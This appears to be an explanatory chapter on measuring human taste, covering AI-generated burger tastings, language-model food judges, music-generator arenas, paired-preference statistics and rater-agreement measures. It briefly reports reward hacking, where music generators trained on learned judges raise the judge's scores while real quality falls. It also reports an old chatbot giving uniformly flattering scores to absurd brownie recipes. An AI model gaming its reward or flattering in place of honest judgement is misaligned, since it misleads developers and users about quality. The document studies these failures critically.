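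The Big Mac was the only burger that didn't come fresh from the restaurant's kitchen. The researchers kept it on a heated tray, and the texture paper lists the difference in preparation as a possible confounder. Only 32% of diners called the Big Mac moist, compared with 60% for the first beef burger, and the recipe or the tray could explain the difference. Diners may also have recognised the Big Mac, which would have made the test less blind. Tac and colleagues chose it because it is familiar all over the world, and the questionnaire didn't ask whether anyone had recognised it.

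The chef also had a lot of freedom. Tac and colleagues told the chef not to add or remove ingredients and to keep their proportions, except for salt, which was to taste. The chef decided everything else, including what went into the patty and what went on top, how to cook it, and which varieties to buy. The instructions also asked for the chefs' "best creativity and artistic skills". The generated recipe for the winning burger listed "other cheese" and "other sauce", for which the chef chose Gruyère and rémoulade. The chef also fried the patty on a bed of shaved onions.

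Having a chef cook the generated recipe was legitimate, but it meant that the survey compared a fresh burger from a restaurant kitchen with a fast-food burger from a warming tray. The fresh burger won by 0.4 points, and might well have won no matter who wrote the recipe. The survey didn't include a popular human recipe from the same database, cooked by the same chef with the same instructions. If the generated burger had matched or beaten that one, the credit would clearly belong to the model.

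The sample size also depends on the claim. The 101 diners are a respectable sample for showing that people like this particular burger. But the claim that the model writes delicious recipes has a sample of two, because only two recipes were tested, and adding diners would not increase it.

### A plant-based burger that tied with the Big Mac

In October 2026, Tac and Kuhl reported a second survey. They had added 469 plant-based recipes to the training data and generated six new burgers, which another 101 diners tasted in a restaurant in San Francisco. The mushroom burger got 5.3 for overall liking, the same as the Big Mac. It scored slightly higher on flavour (5.5 against 5.4) and slightly lower on texture (5.0 against 5.2). The next best, made from chickpeas, got 4.6, and a savoury oat burger got 3.1.

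The weakness of this comparison is that different groups scored the Big Mac and the mushroom burger in separate surveys, and one group may have been more generous. The first group tasted the Big Mac alongside two good beef burgers, while the second tasted the mushroom burger alongside five mostly unpopular plant burgers, which may have made it seem better. Serving the same burger in both surveys would have shown whether the second group scored more generously. The bean burger was served in both, but the researchers asked the chef to prepare it differently the second time.

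The tie is also less exact than it looks. If the scores in both surveys had a standard deviation of about 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −0.4 to +0.4. The "delicious" burger and the Big Mac differed by 0.4 in the first study, so this result can't rule out a difference that large in either direction.

The chef contributed more this time, changing even the quantities. The written guidelines had said to use the given weights unchanged and to grind or chop the mushrooms into a patty, but the final protocol stacks whole marinated portobello caps. "Plant-based" describes only the burger's main ingredient. The burger also contained 53 grams of provolone, and the melted cheese may account for some of its success.

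Some evidence suggests that the model's choice of ingredients sets the general character of a burger, however the chef cooks it. The bean burgers in the two surveys had the same ingredients in different amounts, and diners described them with nearly the same words. The two mushroom burgers, which had different recipes, were broadly similar but easier to tell apart. How much people like a burger may depend more on the cooking, but neither survey separated the effect of the cooking from that of the ingredients.

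### Can a language model stand in for the tasters?

Tastings are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient to ask a language model instead. Torrico tried this with 15 hypothetical brownie recipes, prompting ChatGPT 3.5 to act as an experienced taster and describe each brownie. Torrico then gave the model each of its descriptions and asked it to score the brownie's quality out of 10.

Every brownie scored between 8.5 and 9.5. One that replaced all the sugar with citric acid, which made up 20% of the recipe, scored 9.5, the same as the standard brownie. Another combined citric acid with fish oil and worm meal and scored 8.5. Nobody baked any of these, so there are no human scores to compare with, but a brownie that is one-fifth citric acid would almost certainly taste bad.

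Torrico suggests that the positive bias comes from the training data, since most writing about food is favourable. The prompts probably added to it. The first included an instruction not to mention the ingredients, so in the second the model had to score a flattering description that left out the citric acid. The model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would do.

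Asking a model to compare two products avoids the problem of flattery, because the model has to pick one even if it would praise both. *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (Thomas, Yee and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the ingredients and nutritional values of pairs of plant-based products and asked which one a tasting panel had rated higher. At least 100 American omnivores had tasted each product. The test used only pairs whose panel ratings differed significantly.

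On overall satisfaction, the best model, o1-preview, was right 64% of the time. GPT-4o was right 39% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A simple rule that picks the product with more fat and salt got 73%. These models are old too, but the rule's score shows that a model can beat chance just by knowing that people like fat and salt.

The newest test, *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026), uses panel data from the same source, which is now much larger. The data include more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based products, from bacon to yogurt. The task was to say which of two products the panel had found more similar to the animal version, which is related to liking but not the same.

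Gemini 3.1 Pro got 65.4% of the pairs right using ingredients, nutritional values and photographs. The best system, which combined Gemini with a statistical model trained on the panel's ratings of other products, got 68.3%. Thomas and colleagues estimate that no model could exceed about 82.5%, because the panel's averages are noisy. They also tested whether Gemini was simply recognising famous brands by asking it to judge without them, which made almost no difference.

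For comparison, the median taster's ratings put two products in the same order as the average of the rest of the panel 65.0% of the time. On the pairs that tasters had rated, the best system scored 66.1%, a panel of three people 68.5% and a panel of five 72.5%.

The best system is about as good as one typical taster, without tasting the food. This is a modest result, because one typical taster is a poor guide to what a hundred people think, which is why the burger surveys recruited a hundred. Thomas and colleagues think the system could be useful to small companies that rely on three to five of their own staff. On these numbers, five staff would probably still do better, though the margins of error overlap.

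A weak predictor can nevertheless be worth having when there are many candidates. Suppose a developer keeps only the recipes with the highest predicted scores. If predictions and true scores both follow bell curves, the average true score rises by

gain = ρ × (σ / μ) × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)).

Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and true scores, σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of the true scores, and z is the cut-off in standard deviations. For the top 5%, the last factor is about 2.06. Thomas and colleagues calculate a gain of 32% from the figures for burgers, where σ / μ is 0.19 and the correlation is 0.81. Burgers are a favourable choice, because the system's rank correlation with the panel across all the categories was only 0.42, which would halve the gain to about 16%.

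This could suit a model that generates a million burger recipes when the best available way to choose among them is to count how often each one repeats. But the products in *TasteBench* were already on the market, with finished recipes and, in most cases, photographs. A newly generated recipe has no photograph or cooking method, and its ingredient list is the same whether the chef chops the mushrooms into a patty or stacks them whole under melted cheese.

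## Paired preference tests: comparing generated music clips

Diners in the burger surveys scored each burger, but researchers who test music generators more often play two clips and ask which one the listener prefers. In a paired comparison like this, the listener doesn't need to decide what a 5 means or remember how strictly they were scoring an hour ago. But a vote for clip A doesn't show whether A was slightly better or far better, or whether both clips were terrible.

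### From votes to scores

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of how people choose between two things. It works like d′ in the smell tests, with a bell curve of impressions for each clip, except that the impression is now of how good the clip is. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μA and μB, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √2).

The √2 is there because the difference between two varying impressions varies more than either impression alone.

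Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in 1952 that gives almost the same predictions with simpler arithmetic. Each clip has a positive strength π, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = πA / (πA + πB).

If a clip's score s is the logarithm of its strength, this turns into σ(sA − sB), the formula that Ma and colleagues used to train their reward model. The gap between two scores is then the log-odds of a win:

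sA − sB = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose clip A wins 60% of its votes against clip B. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the gap in log-odds is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. On Thurstone's scale, the same result is a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations.

The models become useful when there are more than two clips. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the two gaps in Bradley-Terry score add up to 0.81, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. Thurstone's model also gives 69%. Researchers can use this to estimate how A would do against C even if nobody has compared them. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, then ranks the clips by score. Many leaderboards convert the scores to the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

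### What a 60% win rate can hide

If each listener votes once and clip A wins 60% of the votes, each listener might have a 60% chance of choosing A on any given day, or 60% of listeners might always prefer A while the other 40% always prefer B. Both cases give the same expected result and the same Bradley-Terry gap of 0.41.

A developer loses very little by offering A to everybody if all listeners waver between the two clips. If their tastes are fixed, however, that choice disappoints the same 40% of listeners every time, and the developer would do better to find out who they are.

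When 60% of listeners choose clip A over clip B, the only way to tell whether their tastes are fixed or each listener wavers, choosing A 60% of the time, is to play the same pair to the same listeners again. Listeners with fixed tastes will always repeat their first choice, while wavering listeners will repeat it 52% of the time. Recruiting more listeners doesn't answer the question, and neither does checking how often two listeners agree. In both cases, two random listeners both choose A with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time.

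Fixed tastes can cause another problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equally large groups of listeners rank a folk song, a techno track and a string quartet.

| Group | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folk | Techno | Quartet |
| 2 | Techno | Quartet | Folk |
| 3 | Quartet | Folk | Techno |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer folk to techno, so folk wins that comparison with two thirds of the votes. Techno beats the quartet by the same margin, with the votes of groups 1 and 2. But the quartet beats folk, because groups 2 and 3 prefer it. Each listener's preferences are consistent, yet the majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of the three clips can match them all.

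If each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three clips the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, even though the preferred clip in each pair wins 67% of the time. Uneven vote counts make the result worse: with three times as many votes on folk against techno as on each of the other pairs, the model ranks folk first, although two thirds of listeners prefer the quartet to folk. A leaderboard with one score per system can't show a cycle, so researchers have to look for one by comparing each pair's actual win rate with the model's prediction.

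### A survey of twelve music generators

Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, collected 15,600 votes from more than 2,500 people. Each prompt combined three tags for qualities such as genre, instrument and mood, taken from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of real recordings. For 100 of these prompts, the researchers took one clip from each of 12 generators and one real recording with the same tags, then paired each of the 13 clips with every other. This made 78 pairs per prompt, or 7,800 in total. Listeners heard ten seconds of each clip and answered the question "What music clip do you prefer?" The other 7,800 votes were on which clip the tags described better.

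Each participant answered three questions of each kind, plus an attention check that paired a real track with white noise. All participants were between 18 and 34, spoke fluent English and used music streaming services.

The table gives the Bradley-Terry scores for preference. The last two columns show how two automatic metrics ranked the same systems.

| System | Listeners' score | Rank by music encoder | Rank by general sound encoder |
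|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | 1.18 | 3 | 7 |
| Suno v3 | 0.96 | 1 | 5 |
| Udio | 0.58 | 2 | 3 |
| Stable Audio v2 | 0.29 | 7 | 1 |
| MusicGen Large | 0.10 | 4 | 6 |
| Stable Audio v1 | −0.10 | 8 | 2 |
| Riffusion | −0.21 | 9 | 12 |
| MusicGen Small | −0.23 | 6 | 10 |
| MusicGen Medium | −0.23 | 5 | 8 |
| Mustango | −0.61 | 10 | 9 |
| AudioLDM 2 Music | −0.86 | 11 | 4 |
| AudioLDM 2 Large | −1.37 | 12 | 11 |

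By these scores, Suno v3.5 should beat AudioLDM 2 Large in about 93% of comparisons but beat Suno v3 in only about 56%. Each pair of systems got 100 preference votes, and 56 wins out of 100 could easily be luck. The model can still separate the two versions of Suno fairly well because it also uses their results against the 11 other sources.

Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio also beat the real recordings, though this is less impressive because the recordings came from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of freely licensed tracks, not famous ones. The commercial systems and the real recordings had an advantage over the other generators. Their pieces were longer, so the researchers used the ten seconds with the highest average energy from each, while most of the other systems were judged on the only ten seconds they generated. The ranking is also out of date, as Suno has reached version 6.

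No two people voted on the same pair of clips for the same question, and nobody voted twice. The survey can rank the systems for this population, but it can't show how much of each win rate is due to individuals choosing inconsistently and how much is due to differences in taste between people.

### Automatic metrics and how well they match the votes

To avoid running such a survey for every new version, developers most often use the Fréchet audio distance instead. A neural network called an encoder turns recordings into lists of numbers, both for a set of generated clips and for a reference set of real music. A program then fits a multidimensional bell curve to each set's numbers and calculates how far apart the two curves are. A smaller distance means the generated set resembles the real one more closely, in whatever respects the encoder picks up.

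Grötschla and colleagues tried five encoders, and the choice made a large difference. With an encoder trained on music and text descriptions, the correlation between the distance and the listeners' scores is about −0.84, based on the published values. A perfect correlation would be −1, because better systems should have smaller distances. With VGGish, an older encoder for general sounds and the original choice for this metric, the correlation is only about −0.38. Ranking the systems by VGGish distance put the listeners' favourite seventh out of twelve and their second-least favourite fourth.

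The usual metric for how well a clip fits its prompt is the CLAP score. The CLAP model represents text and audio as vectors in the same space, and the score measures how closely the clip's vector and the prompt's vector align in direction. Here too, scores from versions of CLAP trained on music best matched the listeners' judgments.

These correlations are based on averages for 12 systems that differed greatly in quality. A metric that can distinguish Suno from AudioLDM 2 may be useless for comparing two good systems. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, add that distances from different papers aren't comparable if the encoder or the reference set differs. The distance also describes a whole collection, so a developer can't use it to decide which of two clips to keep.

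### Arenas that keep collecting votes

A survey goes out of date as soon as someone releases a new generator. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that collects votes continuously by offering free music in exchange.

A visitor types a request, such as a folk song about a cat. A language model rejects unsuitable requests and identifies those that call for vocals, which go only to systems that can generate them. Two systems then each produce a track. The site waits until both have finished and hides how long the tracks are, because speed and length might influence the vote. The visitor can vote for either track, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The site reveals which systems made the tracks only after the vote. It also offers the preferred track as a download, which rewards people for choosing one and may make ties rarer than they should be.

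Visitors can vote once they have played at least four seconds of each track, and the site records every time they press play or pause. In slides about the project, Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025) report that the median listening time for the first track was three times as long as for the second. Some visitors may have stopped the second track because they disliked it, and others because they had already made up their minds. Researchers can't tell from the records why someone pressed pause, but they can check whether a system still wins among people who heard a decent amount of both tracks, which they couldn't do with vote counts alone.

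A newer arena makes nearly the opposite choice about whose votes count. According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* (updated October 2026), the public can vote, but only votes from the company's vetted evaluators affect the ranking. These evaluators must hear at least ten seconds of each track. The company also adjusts the tracks to about the same loudness, so that a system can't win by being louder. It ranks vocal and instrumental music separately and gives rankings by genre, which can reveal some of the differences in taste that an overall score hides.

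The vetted evaluators probably listen more carefully, but they mostly judge clips made from other people's prompts. Visitors to Music Arena write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, but Kim and colleagues expect these visitors to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI.

Differences in the task can also affect the ranking. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) lists the system's preliminary rating for vocal music in the Artificial Analysis arena as 1105, fourth among the systems shown. Each system in the arena has to write its own lyrics, but the developers supplied the lyrics in their internal test. They therefore warn against treating one result as a replication of the other.

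The ranking also depends on how the votes are summarised. *Shao* (2026) describes a listening arena in which people scored both clips in each pair from 1 to 5. Ranking the eight systems by average score and by Bradley-Terry score gave somewhat different orders. This can happen because the Bradley-Terry score counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Suppose one system beats another by 5 to 4 in six comparisons and loses by 1 to 5 in four. It wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average score is 3.4 against the other system's 4.4. The averages are more useful to a developer who wants to avoid awful songs.

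Arenas usually ask only for an overall preference. In *YuE2* (2026), experts compared a new song generator with six commercial ones on six criteria. They preferred the new system's audio quality in all six match-ups, but preferred it overall in only two.

### Training a generator to please a judge

Developers also use automatic scores to improve the generators. The simplest method is to generate several clips, score them with a learned judge (a reward model, for example), and keep the best. Direct preference optimisation is more ambitious. The judge ranks several clips for each prompt, and training makes the generator more likely to produce high-ranked clips and less likely to produce low-ranked ones.

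A generator may learn to score well with a reward model instead of making music that listeners prefer. The reward model in *TuneJury* was trained on about 17,500 pairs, most of them from the survey by Grötschla and colleagues. It agreed with 71% of 2,035 votes left out of its training data. That is reasonable, given that two of the paper's authors agreed with only 19 and 21 of the recorded votes when they judged 30 pairs from a different set. But on a benchmark with four generators and a set of real recordings, the model ranked the real music third, while people rated it highest.

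To test this judge as a training signal, the researchers had a small generator produce 900 clips, then trained it further on the 90 with the highest scores. With the most aggressive settings, the average score rose from −0.26 to 0.15, but the clips' distance from a reference set of real music also grew, from 1.76 to 2.43. When the researchers repeated the cycle with gentler settings, even the judge's score had fallen below its starting point by the third round.

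*TuneJury* treats this drift as evidence that the judge captures real preferences, since a random score wouldn't produce such a consistent pattern. This argument is weak because a judge that simply gave higher scores to clips with loud drums would also consistently pull the generator away from real music.

### Seven listeners check a rubric

In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (October 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues tried to make the judge harder to exploit by having it assess many qualities at once. Their judges were audio-language models, which can process recordings as well as text. The judge scored each clip from 0 to 10 on seven qualities, including fit to the prompt, melody, rhythm, structure and production quality. The reward was a weighted average of the seven scores, with fit to the prompt counting for a quarter.

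The researchers then measured the results with three automatic metrics that weren't used in the reward: the CLAP score, a predictor of musicians' ratings of songs, and a predictor of audio quality. When they instead trained the generator MusicGen-small on any one of these metrics, that metric improved and at least one of the others got worse. Training on the rubric improved all three, whichever judge supplied the scores. But the gains were small. Predicted audio quality rose by about 0.03 points with the rubric, compared with 0.58 when it was the sole target.

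A rubric doesn't help if the judge's scores don't follow it. One judge, Music Flamingo, gave the same score for all seven qualities on more than 98% of clips when it rated them together. After a larger generator, ACE-Step, trained on these scores, all three outside metrics fell and predicted audio quality dropped by about 15%, but Music Flamingo's ratings rose for all seven qualities. In another experiment, prompts specified a musical key. The judge's scores kept rising during training, but the generator got no better at producing the right key.

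The outside metrics detected these failures, but they are also learned models or formulas, so the researchers finished with a listening test. For each of 40 descriptions, they generated one clip with the trained version of ACE-Step that had done best on the metrics and one with the untrained model. Seven volunteers heard the pairs in random order and preferred the trained model in 36 of 52 judgements (69%).

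Wang and colleagues conclude that listeners can hear the improvement. Their p-value of 0.008 supports this, but their 95% confidence interval, from 48% to 89%, includes 50%, which would mean no preference. The p-value comes from a test that treats the 52 judgements as independent coin flips, but one volunteer with a strong preference for the trained model's style could account for many of the 36 wins. The interval allows for this because it was computed by repeatedly resampling both the listeners and the descriptions. With only seven listeners, the interval deserves more weight than the p-value.

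The number of judgements is also inconsistent with the study's design, in which each listener rated between 10 and 40 pairs. Seven listeners should have produced at least 70 judgements, not 52. The test is encouraging but doesn't establish that people prefer the trained model. It also didn't test the paper's main idea, that a rubric is a better target than a single metric, because volunteers never heard clips from a model trained on a single metric.

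### How dropping close pairs raises a win rate

Listeners often disagree about a pair, and the human study in *MR-FlowDPO* shows that results can depend heavily on how researchers handle those disagreements. Five annotators judged each of 100 pairs, comparing a clip from MelodyFlow with one from a version of it trained further on several automatic rewards. They could also answer that both clips were good or both were bad.

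For the main results, the researchers averaged all the answers for each pair, so a narrow preference counted for less than a strong one. The new generator's net lead (wins minus losses) was 16.7 percentage points overall, with a margin of error of about 10. On fit to the prompt, its lead was 1.9 points with a margin of 9.3, which they describe as comparable performance.

To chart win rates from the same study, the researchers dropped the ambiguous pairs and counted each remaining pair as a win, tie or loss according to its most common answer. From these counts they conclude that the new generator is better on every aspect, including fit to the prompt.

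This kind of filtering makes a lead look bigger. Suppose, for example, that each of the five annotators has a 60% chance of preferring the new system on every pair, and that a pair counts as ambiguous if the annotators split 3 to 2.

| Way of counting | Win rate | Net lead |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts | 60% | 20 points |
| The majority decides each pair | 68% | 37 points |
| The majority decides, without 3–2 splits | 79% | 59 points |

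The new system's net lead has almost tripled although no listener's preference has changed, and the final figure rests on only 42% of the pairs. The lead grew because a majority of five is more predictable than a single vote, and because dropping the close calls removes most of the new system's losses. The 79% correctly describes how often the new system wins when listeners clearly agree, but a reader is likely to take it as the chance that a listener will prefer the new system, which is 60%.

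The same issue affects tests of learned judges. Ma and colleagues started with 2,800 records from Music Arena and removed failed generations, ties and pairs where both clips were bad, which left 1,340. It was sensible to remove ties, because people differ in how similar two clips must be before they call a tie. But a judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs is a poor guide to how it handles the many cases in which people had no clear favourite. The judge in *TuneJury* was right on 67% of the pairs from the survey by Grötschla and colleagues, but on 91% of pairs built from musicians' ratings of whole songs. The song pairs must have been easier, because the researchers had kept only pairs in which the two songs' average ratings differed by at least half a point.

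### A minimum protocol for listening tests

Modrzejewski and colleagues propose nine things that a listening test should do or report. In condensed form, they are:

1. **Prompts and clips.** Explain how the prompts were chosen, how many clips each system made for each prompt, and whether anyone picked clips by hand.
2. **Listeners.** Give their number, recruitment and musical training, and mention any authors among them. Report experts and other listeners separately.
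3. **Order.** Shuffle the clips for each listener, hide the systems' names and balance which system comes first.
4. **Repeated measures.** Have each listener judge several clips from each system, and have several listeners judge each clip.
5. **Intervals.** Give a confidence interval for the difference between systems that allows for variation among both listeners and clips. An interval that includes zero doesn't show which system is better, or that they are equally good.
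6. **Rater effects.** Allow for the fact that votes from one listener, or on one clip, tend to resemble each other. Report agreement between listeners separately.
7. **Multiple comparisons.** Correct for the number of systems and aspects compared, or admit that there was no correction.
8. **Playback.** Describe the equipment, loudness, sound quality and length of the excerpts, including any cuts from longer pieces.
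9. **Independent validation.** If a system trained on a learned judge's scores, publish a human test on the same clips next to those scores.

Paired preference tests are recommended for music without a reference recording. When there is one, as with a system that restores damaged recordings, the preferred test has listeners rate several versions against that recording.

Few studies would meet every item. Grötschla and colleagues had plenty of listeners but asked each one only three preference questions, too few for anyone to hear several clips from each of the 13 sources. Wang and colleagues carried out the human check in item 9, but they needed many more judgements. Their wide interval shows the uncertainty in their result better than the p-value beside it.

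The sixth item contains a useful warning that low agreement doesn't by itself invalidate a comparison, because listeners may simply have different tastes. However, the protocol doesn't require anyone to vote on the same pair twice. Researchers could follow all nine items and still not know whether a 60% win rate came from wavering listeners or from two groups with fixed tastes. They could find out with fairly little extra work by repeating a few pairs in each session, far enough apart that listeners don't remember their first answer.

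## How much of a judgement is shared, personal or noise

A 60% win rate can come from listeners who change their minds or from two groups with fixed but opposing tastes, and ratings are ambiguous in the same way. If a diner gives a burger 7 when the average is 5, she may love that kind of burger, may have been unusually hungry, or may give everything a 7. Psychologists have a standard way to estimate how much each contributes.

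### The parts of a rating

The model treats each rating as a sum of five parts:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + item-by-rater effect + error.

Suppose the mean rating in a survey is 4.5. The mushroom burger averages 5.5, so its item effect is +1. Ben is a harsh rater whose scores average 4, so his rater effect is −0.5. From these facts alone, we would expect Ben to give the burger 4.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 5, but he gives it 7.

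The extra 2 points are some mixture of the item-by-rater effect and error. The item-by-rater effect is Ben's personal taste, or how much more he likes this burger than its popularity and his harshness would predict. It would return if he ate the burger again. The error is noise, such as his mood that day or a mistake in writing down the score, and would be different next time.

One rating isn't enough to tell personal taste from noise. If Ben gives the burger another 7 next week, he probably likes it more than most people do, and if he gives it a 5, the first score was probably a fluke. His second rating is noisy too, so researchers collect repeat ratings from many people on many items and analyse the variances. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of a score's independent parts add up to the variance of the score.

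Subtracting each rater's mean from their ratings removes the rater effects. Two people's ratings of the same burger then have only the item effect in common, so the covariance between them (how far they move together) estimates the variance of shared taste. The covariance between one person's two ratings of the same burger also includes her personal taste. Subtracting the first covariance from the second leaves the variance of personal taste, and the remaining variance is noise.

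Without repeated ratings, we can't calculate the second covariance, so we can't separate personal taste from noise. The burger surveys have this limitation because each diner rated each burger once.

### A worked example

Suppose that, after subtracting each rater's mean, the ratings have a total variance of 1, made up of 0.4 shared taste, 0.4 personal taste and 0.2 noise. Two different raters have only the shared part in common, so their ratings correlate at 0.4. If one rater judges everything twice, both sets of ratings contain the same shared and personal parts, so they correlate at 0.8.

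Averaging over 20 raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the rest by 20, because personal tastes and noise mostly cancel out. The reliability of the average is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 20) = 0.4 / 0.43 ≈ 0.93.

The averages from another 20 raters of the same kind would therefore correlate with these at about 0.93. Yet half of the stable variation in taste (0.4 out of 0.8) is personal. Even if a developer knew almost exactly how much the group likes each burger on average, that would account for only half of the differences in how much a particular diner likes them.

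The 0.93 would be the same whether the 0.6 were pure noise, with everybody having identical tastes but expressing them badly, or pure personal taste, with everybody perfectly consistent. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to cook.

Real data can look much like the example. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports beauty ratings for a large set of photographs. The average ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, while one person's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40.

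### What the usual statistics leave out

Most papers report a single number for agreement. A common choice is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from the items. For one rater it is

shared / (shared + personal + noise),

which is 0.4 in the worked example. For the average of k raters, the personal and noise terms are divided by k, which gives 0.93 with 20 raters. Both numbers are intraclass correlations, so a paper has to specify which one it means. A stricter version also counts differences between harsh and generous raters as disagreement.

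Cronbach's alpha began as a measure of whether the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Researchers adapt it to ratings by treating the raters as the questions. If k raters correlate with one another at r on average, then

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

Cronbach's alpha is essentially the intraclass correlation for an average, so it rises with the number of raters. If the ratings of 100 people correlate with each other at only 0.1, alpha is still 0.92. Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once more* that researchers on facial attractiveness had mistaken high alphas for strong agreement between individuals, and so concluded that people largely share the same standards. In three experiments, Hönekopp found that personal taste influenced judgements of attractiveness about as much as shared taste did.

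Hönekopp introduced the beholder index to measure that balance directly:

beholder index = personal / (personal + shared).

The index runs from 0, when all stable taste is shared, to 1, when it is all personal. A second version adds the variance of the rater effects to the personal part, which assumes that a generous rater really does like everything more. The first version also equals 1 minus the ratio of the correlation between raters to the correlation of raters with themselves, which is 1 − 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 in the worked example. The index leaves out noise, so it would also be 0.5 if shared and personal taste were each 0.05 of the variance and the other 0.9 were noise.

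Votes and labels need other statistics because they aren't points on a scale. Fleiss' kappa compares how often pairs of raters agree (P) with how often they would agree by chance (C), given how common each answer is:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C).

Suppose raters label clips as sad or not sad and agree 80% of the time. If half the labels are "sad", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. If only a tenth are "sad", chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and kappa is −0.11 for the same 80% agreement. A low kappa may therefore mean that the collection contains few sad clips.

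Kappa also treats a 6 and a 7 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 7. Krippendorff's alpha can take distance into account, and it copes with missing ratings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

If a chance-corrected agreement statistic measures disagreement as the squared difference between two ratings, then in a large sample it equals the strict intraclass correlation, which is the shared variance divided by the total variance, including rater effects. Neither statistic distinguishes people with different tastes from people who rate the same thing differently each time.

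All these numbers also depend on which items the researchers choose. Suppose a developer drops the worst burgers from the worked example, so that the shared variance falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The correlation between raters falls to 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.14 and the beholder index rises to 0.8, although nobody's taste has changed. As generators stop producing obvious failures, raters will probably seem to agree less.

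### How much of odour pleasantness is shared?

Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, tested 225 people from nine non-Western cultures, including hunter-gatherers in Thailand and Malaysia, farmers in Ecuador and city dwellers in Mexico. Each person smelled ten pens, each containing one kind of molecule, and lined them up from most to least pleasant. Ranking avoided number scales, which some of the communities don't normally use. It also removed the rater effect, because everyone had to use the same ten ranks.

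The molecule accounted for 41% of the variance in the ranks, culture for 6% and the individual for 54% (the total is 101% because of rounding). The 6% is partly chance, because culture still explained 2% when the researchers randomly shuffled people between cultures.

The 54% is an upper limit on personal taste because it also includes noise. Arshamian and colleagues call it "individual variability or personal taste" in their abstract, but in the main text they define it as everything that the molecule and culture don't explain, which combines individual preference with perceptual and task-related noise. We can make a rough guess at the split using the correlation of 0.81 from the 60 people who rated the pleasantness of six odours twice, a week apart. If the people in the nine cultures were equally consistent, about 19 points of the 54 would be noise and 35 would be personal taste. Shared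 taste would then be slightly larger than personal taste for these odours, but the researchers chose the ten molecules to range from unpleasant to pleasant, which increases the shared part.

Averages again make people look more alike than they are. The average rankings of the different cultures correlated at 0.82. But two people from the same culture put a random pair of odours in the same order only about 66% of the time, compared with 64% for people from different cultures. (These percentages come from the published rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.28.)

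A larger study, *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals* (Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues, 2025), compared people in 16 regions, from Argentina to Japan. Region explained 9.6% of the variance, age 1.1% and gender 0.3%. The remaining 89% was unexplained, which at first seems to give the individual a much bigger role.

That 89% isn't comparable with the 54%, because the two studies analysed different things. Drnovsek and colleagues had people rate odours on 12 qualities, such as pleasant, intense and edible. For each quality, they subtracted each odour's average rating from the person's rating of it, then averaged that person's differences across all the odours. The subtraction removes the item effect, and the averaging removes most of the person's taste for particular odours. This leaves mainly the rater effect, for example whether someone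 finds smells in general more pleasant than other people do.

Region explained 17% of the variance in how intense people found the odours and 8% in how pleasant they found them. In an analysis of how similar each pair of odours was, based on people's ratings, region explained 8.2%. In both analyses, the unexplained part includes noise as well as lasting differences between people.

### Faces, abstract art and singing voices

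*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) separated personal taste from noise by having 95 women, mostly psychology students, rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart, on a 7-point scale. About half of them rated according to their own taste. Their beholder index, the share of stable taste that is personal, was 0.36 for faces and 0.74 for abstract art.

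Cronbach's alpha can be high even when individual raters agree little. It was 0.92 for the artworks, although two raters' scores correlated at only about 0.2 on average. The formula also gives 0.92 for 47 raters with that average correlation.

The researchers told the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate what people in general would like. This did little to isolate shared taste. The index fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 for art and from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces, and noise in the art ratings rose from 23% to 31% of the total variance. People evidently differ in what they think others like in abstract art. A developer who wants to know what is popular would do better to ask many people what they like themselves.

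Repeating a rating measures noise fairly only if people judge the item afresh instead of remembering their first answer. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, tested this by giving each of 75 photographs a name, such as Rose or Fred. Fifty people rated the beauty of the photographs from 1 to 7 and then rated them again. In a separate round, they saw only the names and rated the photographs from memory.

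The second ratings differed from the first with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the ratings from memory differed from the first with a standard deviation of 2.23. Pombo and colleagues assume that people form a second rating by combining a fresh look with a memory, and give more weight to whichever is more reliable. If so, the standard deviation for a fresh look alone follows from

1 / σ² = 1 / 0.91² − 1 / 2.23²,

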